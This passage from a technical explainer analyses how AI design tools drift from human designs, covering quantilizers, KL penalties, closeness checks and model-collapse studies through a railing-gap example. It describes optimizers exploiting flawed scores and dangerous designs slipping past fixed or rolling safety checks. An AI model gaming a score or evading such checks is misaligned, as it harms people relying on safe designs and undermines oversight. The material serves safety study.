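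This schedule makes sense in a search for new materials, where known crystals are only a starting point and slower calculations can check the best candidates. It would be a poor way to protect an unstated constraint, because selection drift enters through the highest-scoring designs, which this penalty restrains least.

Even a constant penalty has limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this mathematically by treating a score as the true value of an output plus an error. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, a generator can reach any average score while its divergence from the reference model stays close to zero and its true value stays no better than the reference model's. It does this by producing ordinary outputs nearly all the time and, very occasionally, one with an enormous error. A design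 tool could run into such errors if its simulator sometimes returned an absurdly good result for a malformed shape.

Loosening the penalty also raises true value when large errors are extremely rare and unrelated to that value. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text and found their scores consistent with this milder kind of error. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to value in practice, and the railing example supports that doubt. The same wide gap that saves steel lets a child through, so the designs the objective overrates most are also the most dangerous.

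The reference model only approximates the human designs, which creates a different problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a tool can be close to a model that fits people well and still be infinitely far from people. Suppose no human designer ever leaves out a railing's bottom rail. A finite corpus can't establish this, so a model fitted to it gives the omission some probability, say 1 in 1,000. A tool that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it leaves out the rail once in 1,000 designs and people never do.

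Cohen and colleagues also show that the problem is worst in new situations. An ideal statistical imitator must give some probability to simple behavior it has never seen anyone rule out, and a search can exploit this with only a small increase in divergence. Adding training data helps extremely slowly, because simple situations that nobody has met before keep turning up. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, the researchers found a milder effect, which they call bad but not catastrophic. A nearest-neighbor check avoids this particular problem because it compares each new design directly with the stored ones.

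### Why the quantilizer's guarantee needs a frozen base

A quantilizer gives a firmer guarantee than a penalty, provided the trusted distribution it samples from stays the same. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the method in 2016. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the trusted distribution and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

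Let D(x) be the probability of design x under the trusted distribution. Discarding the lower-scoring designs can multiply the probability of any remaining one by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer picks x with probability at most D(x)/q. If the harm from each design is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* gives the examples of at most 10 times the harm at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01. The guarantee is attractive for unstated constraints because nobody has to know what the harm is or how to measure it.

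*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the unstated part of a design's value. If unmeasured features can add value as well as subtract it, human designs may have a good average even though a few are terrible. Suppose the unstated value averages zero among human designs and is 1 for the best design. At q = 0.1, the guarantee permits an average unstated loss of up to 9. Without an upper limit there is no guarantee, and the safest choice is to copy people without selection.

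Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each a flawed score. One task rewarded a walker for leaning forward instead of for moving and staying upright. Quantilizers did better on the intended goal than full optimizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the walking task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The software only approximated a true quantilizer and learned from a limited sample of demonstrations, which may explain the weaker results.

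The theory doesn't cover a base that changes from round to round, but the same arithmetic extends to it. If H is the expected harm of the human designs and every round draws on the frozen human distribution D, the expected harm in any round is at most H/q. If each round's output instead becomes the base for the next, the probability of a design x is at most D(x)/q in round 1. Round 2 can multiply that by 1/q again, to D(x)/q², and after t rounds the limit on expected harm is H/qᵗ.

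With q = 0.1 and a harm that affects one human design in a million, a frozen base keeps the risk at or below 1 in 100,000 in every round. With a rolling base, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000 after three rounds and to 1 after six, when it no longer restricts the risk. The risk can actually reach these limits if the score stays the same, because taking the top tenth of the top tenth is then the same as taking the top hundredth of the original designs, and any harm concentrated there becomes ten times as common each round. Mixing enough human designs into each new base can keep the limit finite.

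Adding fresh variation each round raises the risk by more than a factor of 1/qᵗ. In the railing example, keeping the widest 38% of human-designed gaps raises the average to 85 mm, and about one railing in 12,000 then has gaps of 100 mm or more. But the tool in the example refits a bell curve around 85 mm with the original spread, which raises that share to one in 740 after a single round. After four rounds, the quantilizer limit on the share would be 0.15%, but in the example it reaches 50%. The limit is guaranteed only for designs drawn from the trusted distribution, and the refitted model generates designs that were very rare in it.

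Even with a frozen base, the guarantee covers only harm that each design causes by itself. Suppose each new house sends slightly more rainwater into a shared sewer, which floods only when most houses do this. A tool that favors such houses can make each one up to 1/q times as likely, so a street of n such houses can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extends the method to long sequences of decisions, building on a version that requires harms to be independent.

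### How far a rolling check lets designs move

A rolling check compares each round only with the one before it, so it can miss a large drift made up of small steps. For two bell curves with equal spread, the KL divergence is half the square of the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives a divergence of ½ × 1² = 0.5 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If every round makes the same shift, a rolling check measures 0.5 nats each time. After ten rounds, the average has moved ten standard deviations and the divergence from the original designs is ½ × 10² = 50 nats, ten times the sum of the individual steps.

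In the railing example, one standard deviation is 5 mm. The table compares the rolling reference with a frozen one that allows the same step.

| Round | Average gap, rolling reference | Divergence from previous round | Divergence from human designs | Average gap, frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 mm | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats | 85 mm |
| 2 | 90 mm | 0.5 nats | 2 nats | 85 mm |
| 4 | 100 mm | 0.5 nats | 8 nats | 85 mm |
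| 10 | 130 mm | 0.5 nats | 50 nats | 85 mm |

With the rolling reference, a threshold above 0.5 nats would never raise an alarm, but a threshold of 1 nat measured from the human designs would raise one in round 2.

The frozen reference prevents further drift but does not reverse the initial shift away from the human designs. In every round, about one railing in 740 has gaps of 100 mm or more, roughly 43 times the rate of one in 32,000 among the human designs. The number of dangerous railings in use keeps growing as clients build more of the AI's designs.

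The 85 mm figure also assumes that the check controls the average of each round's designs. A developer could instead reject any railing whose gap exceeds the 95th percentile of human gaps, about 88 mm. If the tool kept training on its own newest designs, its proposals would cluster near that cutoff, and the average could rise above 85 mm but never reach 88 mm. No railing with a 100 mm gap would pass in any round, but the check would also reject one human railing in 20. If the cutoff moved up with the average, it would reach 103 mm by round 4 and start admitting dangerous railings.

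### Needs that the distance does not measure

The check looks easy in the gap-width example because the program measures the feature that matters. If it recorded only weight and height, a railing with 130 mm gaps could match the human corpus perfectly. But if the program records many features, ordinary values in most of them can mask a dangerous value in one. Suppose the check adds up the squared deviations of all features from the human average, the features vary independently, and the cutoff rejects 5% of human designs. A railing with 100 mm gaps that is otherwise ordinary then passes about 7% of the time with 12 features and about 75% with 100. Separate limits on individual features prevent this, but they miss dangerous combinations such as a low guard with horizontal bars.

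The crystal study contains a real example of a property that the reward failed to capture. Hsu and colleagues wanted crystals whose symmetry guarantees an equal electrical response in two directions. Without that symmetry, the two responses can match by coincidence, but a small distortion can make them differ. They trained two generators with the same reward, one that builds in symmetry and one that places atoms freely. Both reached similar average rewards, even though 50.1% of the crystals from the symmetric generator had symmetry that guarantees the equal response, compared with 1.4% from the other.

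For design tools, this is a reason to keep the complete records of the human-made designs, including drawings, sites and intended users, and not just the numbers used in the current check. If engineers later learn that another feature matters, they can measure it in the old designs and add it to the check, which they couldn't do if the archive held only weight and height.

### Repeated search against the same test

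A test that never changes keeps the same weaknesses, and a tool that searches against it for long enough will probably find them. Suppose a dangerous design gets past the test once in 10,000 tries, and the tool makes 16,384 tries in a round, as many as in the glider study. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous design gets through is 81% in one round and almost 100% over ten.

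If designs that wrongly pass also score well, the next model trains on them and proposes more like them, so the error rate per try rises above one in 10,000. Freezing the reference set does not prevent this, because the increase does not come from changes to the reference designs. The developer can also raise the error rate unintentionally by adjusting the tool's settings until more of its designs pass.

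Fath Lipaei and colleagues recommend setting aside new validation data after every change to the model, the margins or the search, and warn against using their 60 simulations for tuning. This is easy when a simulator supplies the data, but a human corpus is finite, and each part becomes less useful for testing every time a developer uses it. The same problem arises when analysts run many analyses on one data set. One statistical remedy, the reusable holdout, adds random noise to the results so that analysts learn little about the quirks of the hidden data. Developers could apply this idea to a closeness check by reporting only pass or fail, with a slightly random cutoff, so that the search has no exact distance to reduce. They could also reserve some of the human designs for occasional audits.

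### When the measuring tool changes

Even if a developer freezes every reference design, the anchor can still move if the way the program measures distance changes. This can happen even in a simple check that divides each feature by its spread. In the railing example, suppose the developer recalculates the spread each time from the whole archive. Once the archive holds equal numbers of human railings and railings from rounds 1, 2 and 3, the standard deviation has grown from 5 mm to 7.5 mm. A 100 mm gap is then only 2.7 standard deviations from the human average instead of four, so it would pass a cutoff of three.

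Changes in how a tool measures distance are harder to see when it uses a neural network. Many tools use an encoder, a network that turns a drawing or 3D model into a list of numbers, and measure the distance between those lists. An encoder trained on the newer designs learns from them which differences matter. If gap width varies a lot among generated railings, the new encoder may treat it as ordinary variation and give a railing with dangerously wide gaps nearly the same numbers as the human-made ones.

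The remedy is to freeze the encoder, the scaling and the cutoff along with the reference designs. The glider study did nearly this by fixing the feature scaling and the cutoff, and the crystal study by fixing the reference generator and the models that predicted each crystal's properties. However, an old encoder may describe new kinds of design badly. A developer who must replace it can at least run the previously rejected designs through the new encoder and investigate any that now pass.

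### Old designs and old mistakes

A frozen reference keeps whatever its makers got wrong, such as the 6-inch railing gaps that American codes still allowed in 1985. It can also block improvements, because a much safer railing can be just as far from the reference as a much more dangerous one. If the 1985 gaps had averaged 140 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, a railing with 100 mm gaps would have been eight standard deviations from the average. Quantilizers have the same weakness because they only limit harm to a multiple of the harm in the human designs. A limit of ten times that harm may be tolerable if the harm is small, but not if it is common.

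The check also becomes less informative as the reference set ages, even if the original designs contain no mistakes. New materials, uses and regulations lead people, for good reasons, to make designs that lie far from everything in the set. A developer can watch for this by running newly made human designs through the check. If the cutoff rejected 5% of human designs when the developer set it and rejects 20% of new ones five years later, human practice has moved away from the reference set.

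Cohen and colleagues suggest handling unfamiliar situations differently, with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a trusted person would do. In theory this avoids the weakness they found in ordinary imitators, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they could not test it. A design tool could apply the principle more crudely by sending designs far from the reference set to an engineer instead of rejecting them. Someone would still have to decide whether to add each approved design to the reference set, because each addition slightly changes what later designs are compared with.

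## Holding a fixed share of human designs in each round's training data

A frozen reference limits which designs a tool may put forward, but the model that proposes them can still learn from anything in the archive. If clients accept ten AI designs for every new human one, the archive and the training data soon consist mostly of AI designs. A developer can prevent this by fixing the human share, h, which is the weight of human-made designs in each round's data. Published theory suggests that even a small share stops random errors from building up without limit. A much larger share is needed to counter a search that always pushes designs in the same direction.

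### Setting the share

A developer can set h by sampling or by weighting. To sample, the training program fills each batch so that, for example, half of the designs come from people and half from the tool. To weight, it uses the whole archive but counts some designs more heavily than others. In an archive of 10,000 human designs and 90,000 generated ones, a share of 0.5 means that each human design counts nine times as much as each generated one. If the tool adds another 900,000 designs, the factor rises to 99. Either way, the model learns from the same mixture:

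training data = h × human designs + (1 − h) × generated designs

Xie and Hu apply a similar formula to models in general and let its weights change from round to round. They add that the generated share is safe only below a limit that depends on the task. Both methods also require the developer to know which designs people made, so if the records are wrong, the actual share of human designs will differ from the stated one.

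### Reused designs and new ones

The human part of the mixture can be the original corpus, reused in every round, or designs people have made since the last round. Reusing the corpus avoids the expense of collecting new designs, but it adds no information. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, compare it to bootstrapping, a statistical method that repeatedly redraws samples from one data set. Redrawing helps estimate uncertainty but can't reveal anything the original data did not contain.

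Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, tested both options and also tried using no real data. They trained image generators on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits, then trained several successive generations on the output. With only generated images, quality and variety fell. Keeping the full set of real face photographs in every round slowed the decline, but they concluded that fixed real data only delays it.

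New real data gave a better result, with the error leveling off after a few rounds at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. One test used 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones in each round. The error also leveled off in a simpler test with bell curves, which used 100 new real points and 900 generated ones, a real share of only 10%.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result about reused data in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. They proved that retraining moves a model back toward the best achievable one if the first model is close enough to it and each round uses fewer than half as many generated examples as real ones. The proof requires the real share, h, to exceed two thirds, or somewhat more if that type of model fits the data poorly, but a smaller share may also work.

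Experiments suggest that keeping a fixed share of real images in each round's training data sometimes keeps an image generator stable. On 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals, a strong generator stayed stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images. On 70,000 faces, it stayed stable only when there were fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Every model tested got worse when it trained only on its own output.

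The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the experiments differed. In the face experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the pool of generated images grew every round, so the share of real images kept falling, while Bertrand and colleagues held that share constant. Alemohammad's group also trained each model from scratch, whereas Bertrand's adjusted the previous one. Reused real data seems to keep a model stable if its share stays fixed and fairly large, but it probably can't improve the model. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), loops that avoid a full collapse in this way still level off at a lower quality than the first generation, whereas studies have prevented the decline with new real data or an outside check on the generated data.

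An anchor only has to preserve what the human corpus already contains, so reusing the same human designs each round works well. New human designs add what people have learned since, such as the narrower railing gaps that American codes adopted in the 1990s. But they are less independent of AI output than new photographs of faces are, because a designer who sees wide-gapped railings on every new building may start to draw them too.

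### How small a share prevents collapse

Two claims about tiny shares seem to contradict each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that even 1% real data changes the outcome compared with replacing all of it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. (*Context Collapse* (2026) gives this second figure as 0.1%, but the paper's own abstract gives 1%.)

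Both can be true because they use "collapse" for different things. In the first case, the error keeps growing from one round to the next. In the second, it stops shrinking as the data set gets larger. Dohmatob and colleagues studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. For a large data set of n examples, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + (1 − h)²c²

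where σ² is the random noise in the data and c² measures how far the synthetic examples are from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second alone, so the error can never fall below (1 − h)²c².

With 1% synthetic data, this floor is c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features, the error from limited data equals the floor at a million examples. With 10,000 designs, which would be a large corpus of railings, that error is 100 times the floor, and a developer would not notice the effect of the 1%. If half of those 10,000 designs are synthetic, the floor is 25 times the error from limited data.

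Experiments agree with the general pattern. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small language model on 2.2 million simple stories and mixed in stories that another model had written. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that more training text normally brings, even though the synthetic stories were coherent. In theory, changing the weight given to the synthetic data did not solve the problem either, because the best weight approaches zero as the data set grows.

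Mixing in real data at every round worked better. In the analysis, the effect of a bad start fades, and the error settles at 1/(1 − (1 − h)²) times its normal level, or 1.33 times when half the data is real (h = 0.5). But training on the real half alone worked better still, so mixing in real data mostly offset the harm from the synthetic data. With almost no real data, the error rose by a fixed amount each round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple statistical model of language. In that model, collapse always happens with synthetic data alone, and a developer who mixes in real data still has to choose the amount of synthetic data carefully.

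### The most accurate weight

He and colleagues found that generated data can help when older real data is no longer available, perhaps because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep it. In their framework, each round uses n newly collected real examples and m examples generated by the previous model. The generated examples preserve some information from the older real data.

Let E be the squared error of the model, measured in multiples of the error from one round's real data alone, and let k = n/m. With weight h on the real data, the error changes like this:

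E(next) = (1 − h)²E + (1 − h)²k + h²

The first term is the previous model's error, which passes into the generated data. The second comes from drawing only m examples from that model, and the third from having only n new real examples. After many rounds, E settles at (h² + (1 − h)²k)/(1 − (1 − h)²). This is lowest when

h = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

With equal numbers of real and generated examples, k = 1 and the best weight is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is 1 divided by the golden ratio. The error settles at about 0.618 times the error with the new real data alone, a 38% reduction. In simulations with 100 real and 100 generated examples in each of 200 rounds, the best weight was also about 0.62.

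The golden ratio gives the best weight only when there are equal numbers of real and generated examples. With ten generated examples for every real one, the best weight on the real data is 0.27, and the error also settles at 0.27. Pooling the examples would give the real ones a weight of 0.09, and the error would settle at 0.52. Pooling always gives a larger error than the best weight, but at equal numbers the difference is small (0.667 against 0.618).

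Very low weights on real data can be much more harmful. When He and colleagues estimated the spread of a bell curve, the error grew without limit if this weight was below a threshold. That threshold is just under 1% with 100 generated examples per round and about 0.1% with 1,000. This supports the claim that a tiny amount of real data can prevent unlimited error growth.

All of these results assume that the generated examples are a random sample of the previous model's output, but a design tool feeds back designs selected by a search for high scores.

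### How quickly past errors fade

A fixed share limits drift because each round replaces part of what the model learned from earlier rounds. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, proved a limit on the error of a model trained in such a loop, using the same real data in every round. One part of the limit covers the accumulated shift away from the original data. After t rounds, it is proportional to the error that a single round introduces, multiplied by

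(1 − (1 − h)ᵗ)/h

As h approaches zero, this factor approaches t, so errors add up round after round. For any fixed share, it stays below 1/h. Fu and colleagues conclude that a constant, non-negligible share of real data is enough to control this part, provided that changing one real example has little effect on the model's output many rounds later. But the control weakens as the share shrinks, because the upper bound on the factor rises from 2 at h = 0.5 to 10 at h = 0.1 and 100 at h = 0.01.

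Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied how long errors last in diffusion models, which generate data by removing random noise step by step. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, they proved that, when the errors are small enough, an error from m rounds ago contributes to the current squared distance from the real data with a weight of about (1 − h)²ᵐ, where h is the share of real data in each round's training set. At h = 0.1, an error from ten rounds ago keeps 12% of its original weight. At h = 0.5, the weight drops to 6% after two rounds, and at h = 0.9 it drops to 1% after one.

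One experiment compared real-data shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 over 20 rounds, using 100,000 points per round from a mixture of five bell curves in ten dimensions. It used a simple statistical estimate instead of a neural network. At a share of 0.1, the points gradually scattered and the original clusters blurred. At 0.5, the points spread out somewhat but the clusters survived, and at 0.9 the distribution stayed stable.

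In a similar experiment with small pictures of clothing, the images quickly lost sharpness and variety when the share of real data was 0.1, while larger shares preserved both. Khelifa and colleagues call the real data fresh, but they drew these pictures from the same fixed data set each time, so the image results show the effect of reusing real data. Their chart of how errors fade in the clothing experiment also appears to apply the predicted weights to each round's measured error, so it illustrates the formula more than it tests it.

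The theory also implies that if every round adds at least some minimum error, the model's distance from the real data never goes to zero, however long the loop runs. Selection causes this kind of persistent error.

### The railing example with a human share

In the railing example, the human gaps average 80 mm, and each round's accepted designs average 5 mm wider than the designs the tool learned from. Suppose now that the tool learns from a mixture with human share h, and that it also measures closeness to this mixture. If the latest generated designs are d mm wider than the human ones on average, the mixture is (1 − h)d wider. The next round's designs are therefore wider than the human ones by

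d(next) = (1 − h)d + 5

The drift stops at d = 5/h, so the average new design settles at 80 + 5/h mm. After t rounds, d is 5 × (1 − (1 − h)ᵗ)/h, which is the factor from Fu and colleagues multiplied by the 5 mm push.

| Round | No human designs | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 mm | 85 mm | 85 mm |
| 2 | 90 mm | 89.5 mm | 87.5 mm |
| 3 | 95 mm | 93.6 mm | 88.8 mm |
| 4 | 100 mm | 97.2 mm | 89.4 mm |
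| 5 | 105 mm | 100.5 mm | 89.7 mm |
| 10 | 130 mm | 112.6 mm | 90 mm |
| Settles at | no limit | 130 mm | 90 mm |

With h = 0.1, the average gap passes 100 mm in round 5, only one round later than with no human designs. It eventually levels off at 130 mm, so the loop is mathematically stable, but by then practically every railing lets a small child through. With h = 0.5, the average gap settles at 90 mm, and about one new railing in 44 has gaps of 100 mm or more. To keep the average below 100 mm, h must be above 0.25.

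Random error builds up much less than the selection pushes do. With 100 new designs per round and a 10% human share (h = 0.1), random error settles at about 1.1 mm, while the selection pushes add up to 50 mm. An experiment that measured only random error would therefore make a 10% share look much safer than it is.

The golden-ratio weight has the same weakness. Suppose each round has 100 new human railings and 100 generated ones. A weight of 0.618 reduces the typical random error in the average from 0.5 mm, using the human railings alone, to 0.39 mm. But selection moves the average to 88.1 mm instead of 85 mm, and this drift of about 3 mm is much larger than the 0.1 mm gain in precision.

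New human designs can also weaken the anchor if their designers copy the AI's work. Suppose the gaps in new human railings widen by half as much as those in the generated ones. The same calculation then gives a final drift of 5/(h × 0.5), so a share of 0.5 works like a share of 0.25 and the average settles at 100 mm. If the designers copied the drift completely, the human share would not limit it at all. Keeping the original corpus in the mixture avoids this, but it also preserves old mistakes.

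The size of the push matters as much as the human share. If each round's designs were 10 mm wider than the mixture instead of 5 mm, a share of 0.5 would settle at 100 mm instead of 90 mm. With a human share of 10–15%, like the share of original symmetry classes in the crystal generator, the total shift would settle at 7 to 10 times the push from one round.

### The share a quantilizer needs

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base set of designs. If its output becomes the whole base for the next round, the upper limit on harm grows by a factor of 1/q each round. Including a fixed share of human designs in each base slows this growth and can stop it under the conditions calculated below.

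Let D(x) be the probability of design x among the human designs. Suppose that in round t no design is more than r(t) times as likely in the mixture as it is under D. The quantilizer can multiply its probability by up to 1/q, to r(t)D(x)/q. The next mixture gives weight h to the human designs and 1 − h to this output, so the new limit is

r(t+1) = h + (1 − h)r(t)/q

The limit starts at 1, when the base is entirely human. For q = 0.1 and h = 0.5, it rises to 5.5, 28 and 140.5 over the next three rounds, then keeps growing about fivefold per round. The designs with the highest scores reach this limit if the score stays the same, because the quantilizer keeps them every round.

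The growth stops only if (1 − h)/q is less than 1, which means h must exceed 1 − q. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth therefore needs more than 90% human designs. At h = 0.95, the limit settles at 1.9. Selection can multiply this by up to ten, so the expected harm of the quantilizer's output is at most 19 times that of the human designs, compared with at most 10 times for a frozen base.

If a harm again affects one human design in a million, the quantilizer at h = 0.95 keeps the risk below 1 in 50,000 however many rounds it runs. At h = 0.5, the calculated upper limit on the risk reaches about 1 in 700 by round 4, and from round 9 the calculation no longer limits the risk. Without any human designs, this happens three rounds earlier, in round 6.

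The safe share of h = 0.95 also leaves only 5% of the training data for the tool's own accepted designs, so the tool learns little from them. A developer who finds that unacceptable would have to use a less selective quantilizer, with a larger q.

### Why the two calculations disagree

Using human designs for half of each round's training data stops the drift in the railing example but not in the quantilizer, because selection works differently in the two calculations. In the railing example, selection shifts the average by 5 mm each round, however varied the mixture becomes. A quantilizer keeps a constant fraction of the mixture, so the size of the shift depends on what the mixture contains.

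After the first round, the mixture contains human designs and generated designs with higher scores. If generated designs make up half of the mixture and the search keeps only the top tenth, almost all the designs it keeps are generated ones. Human designs begin to matter only when the generated share of the mixture is smaller than q, the fraction the search keeps, so the threshold for the human share is 1 − q.

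In the railing example, the 5 mm push was one standard deviation of the human gaps, but a mixture of narrow human gaps and wider generated ones varies more than either group. If the tool instead fits a bell curve to the whole mixture each round, keeps the widest 38%, and then produces new designs with the same spread as the mixture, the push grows as the two groups move apart. With h = 0.5, the average passes 100 mm in round 7 and keeps rising, whereas with a constant push it stopped at 90 mm. With h = 0.75, it settles at about 89 mm.

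In this version, the drift has a limit only if h² exceeds k(1 − h), where k is the square of the push measured in standard deviations. The table compares the shares of human designs needed under the two kinds of selection.

| Fraction the search keeps | Human share a quantilizer needs | Human share the refitted bell curve needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 50% | above 54% |
| 38% | above 62% | above 62% |
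| 10% | above 90% | above 79% |
| 1% | above 99% | above 89% |

The 62% figure for the refitted bell curve is again the golden-ratio weight, 0.618. This is a coincidence of algebra, since the best weight h in the framework from He and colleagues satisfies h² = k(1 − h), where k is the ratio of real to generated examples. But it makes 0.618 awkward as a general rule, because in this example the weight that gives the most accurate model without selection is also the weight at which selection drift stops having a limit.

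Few experiments have tested selection in such loops, but one result is consistent with this. Alemohammad and colleagues ran simulations with bell curves in which they made each model produce points closer to its average, much as people keep the most typical-looking images. The stronger this preference was, the fewer generated points they could add to the new real data before the results became worse than with the real data alone. Without the preference, adding generated points always seemed to help. Their selection reduced variety but did not push the average in one direction, so it does not directly test the railing calculation.

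Whether a human share is safe therefore depends on how strongly the tool searches. A share that works with a gentle search can fail when a developer gives the tool more computing power and lets it choose from more candidates. The glider study, for example, selected 20 wings from 16,384, or about 0.12%. A quantilizer that selective would need a human share above 99.88% to keep its limit on harm finite, leaving almost no room in the training data for the tool's own designs.

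## Keeping all earlier designs instead of replacing them

A much simpler policy is to keep the human corpus and every design accepted since, and train the tool on all of it each round. This "accumulate" method needs no target share and no record of who made which design. Researchers have shown that it keeps random error within a fixed limit, whereas replacing the data each round lets the error grow without limit. When a search always pushes designs in one direction, the method greatly slows the drift but does not stop it.

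### How the human share falls

Suppose the archive starts with 1,000 human designs and each round adds 1,000 AI-generated ones. After t rounds, human designs make up 1/(t + 1) of the archive. Their share falls to 50% after one round, 10% after nine and 1% after 99, even though all of them are kept.

The size of the batches matters as much as the number of rounds. If each round adds b times as many designs as the human corpus holds, the human share after t rounds is 1/(1 + bt). The share drops to 9% after one round if each batch is ten times the size of the human corpus, but takes 90 rounds to fall to 10% if each batch is a tenth the size of the corpus.

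A tool that keeps all earlier designs continues to learn from the oldest ones, though they make up a smaller share of its training data each round. By contrast, the medical device makers almost stopped citing surgical meshes from before 1976.

### Why random errors stop adding up

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the main result for a chain of linear regressions. The first model fits real data and then generates new data with fresh random noise. The next model learns from that data, and so on. Let E be the expected squared error of the first model. If every round replaces the data, the nth model has an error of nE. If the data accumulate, its error is

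E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error never rises more than 65% above the first model's.

The error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the training data. The nth model learns from n batches, so noise in the newest batch moves the result only 1/n as far as it would if the model learned from that batch alone. Because the error is a squared distance, this noise adds only 1/n² as much to it.

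*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) calculates the long-run variance of a bell curve that is refitted each round to all the data so far. With 100 new examples a round, the variance levels off at about 98% of the original on average, and with ten a round at about 84%. If each round's data replace the earlier data instead, the variance shrinks to zero. For 100 railings a round, the paper's formula implies that the typical random error in the average gap levels off at about 0.64 mm when all the data are kept, compared with 0.5 mm after the first round. If the data were replaced each round, the error would reach 5 mm after 100 rounds.

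Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested the policy on three types of generative model. They trained small language models on short children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size to train the next. Error on the original stories rose for every model and setting they tried when each new collection replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the earlier data was kept. A generator of 3D molecular shapes, trained on 40,000 examples from drug molecules, gave a similar result over eight rounds, although most of the damage from replacing data came in the first round of generated data.

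The test on photographs of faces was less encouraging. When new data replaced the old, the image generator eventually produced only versions of a single face. Keeping the old data slowed the decline, but the error still rose each round. The generator preserved major differences, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce smaller details, such as glasses and accessories. A design tool that keeps all earlier designs might likewise stop proposing small details, such as a second, lower handrail for children, even while the human examples are still in the archive.

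Keeping old data also gives later models more to train on, which alone could explain the benefit. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old stories each round but generated as many new ones as the full archive would have held. The language models still got worse, though more slowly. In the regression model, the error under this policy grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

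*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that a developer who discards old data must increase the batch size faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. Doubling the batch every round keeps the squared error of an average below twice its starting value, but by round 20 the batch is about a million times its original size. Keeping the old designs requires far fewer new ones.

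### Training on a sample of the archive

An archive that grows every round also takes longer to train on. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in five settings, including bell curves, linear regression and small language models. They kept everything in the archive but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. The error was higher than when models trained on the whole archive and lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually leveled off.

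Sampling protects rare features less well, though. Suppose one human-made railing in 100 has the lower handrail, and none of the generated ones do. After nine rounds, a random sample of 1,000 railings contains one such design on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A tool that uses the whole archive trains on every such design, even if it gives them little weight.

Critics object that accumulation only delays collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded this from their experiments with face images, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence. Shi, Wu and colleagues trained image generators on fixed-size samples from an accumulating archive and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. In one test, the FID had reached 75.7 by the eighth round. The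 generated images had also bunched into tight clusters, and the models increasingly copied their training images instead of making new ones.

Shi and colleagues slowed the decline by choosing training images that were far apart from each other, which lowered the FID to 44.7. On face images, real photographs made up 65% of the eighth round's sample, compared with 12.5% under random sampling. The method needed no labels, and it worked because the real images lay outside the clusters. In the railing example, selecting for variety would pick the widest gaps as well as the narrowest, so it would not protect children in the same way.

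Both sides can be right, because a limit on the error only guarantees that the decline stops somewhere, and eight rounds are too few to show where. If quality levels off only after the tool has lost most rare features, the archive has failed as an anchor even though the error is bounded. *Context Collapse* takes the middle position that careful accumulation can prevent a catastrophe, but generated data still makes it harder for models to improve with scale.

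The number of human designs matters as well as their share. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on mixtures of real and generated answers, adding about 1,000 generated examples helped when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always made the model worse. Training on some data sets of only real examples even produced better results than training on mixtures with ten times as many real examples. A developer with a few hundred human designs may therefore gain from accumulating generated ones, but a developer with many thousands has less reason to train on generated designs.

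### Adding new human designs without labels

Most archives would also gain new human designs, and the developer may not be able to tell them from generated ones. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes this situation for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each round adds a batch of new real examples mixed with examples from the current model. The program then recalculates the average and spread from the whole archive, treating every example alike.

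The paper shows that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if a particular sum grows without limit over the rounds. Each round adds to this sum the expected number of new real examples divided by the size of the whole archive.

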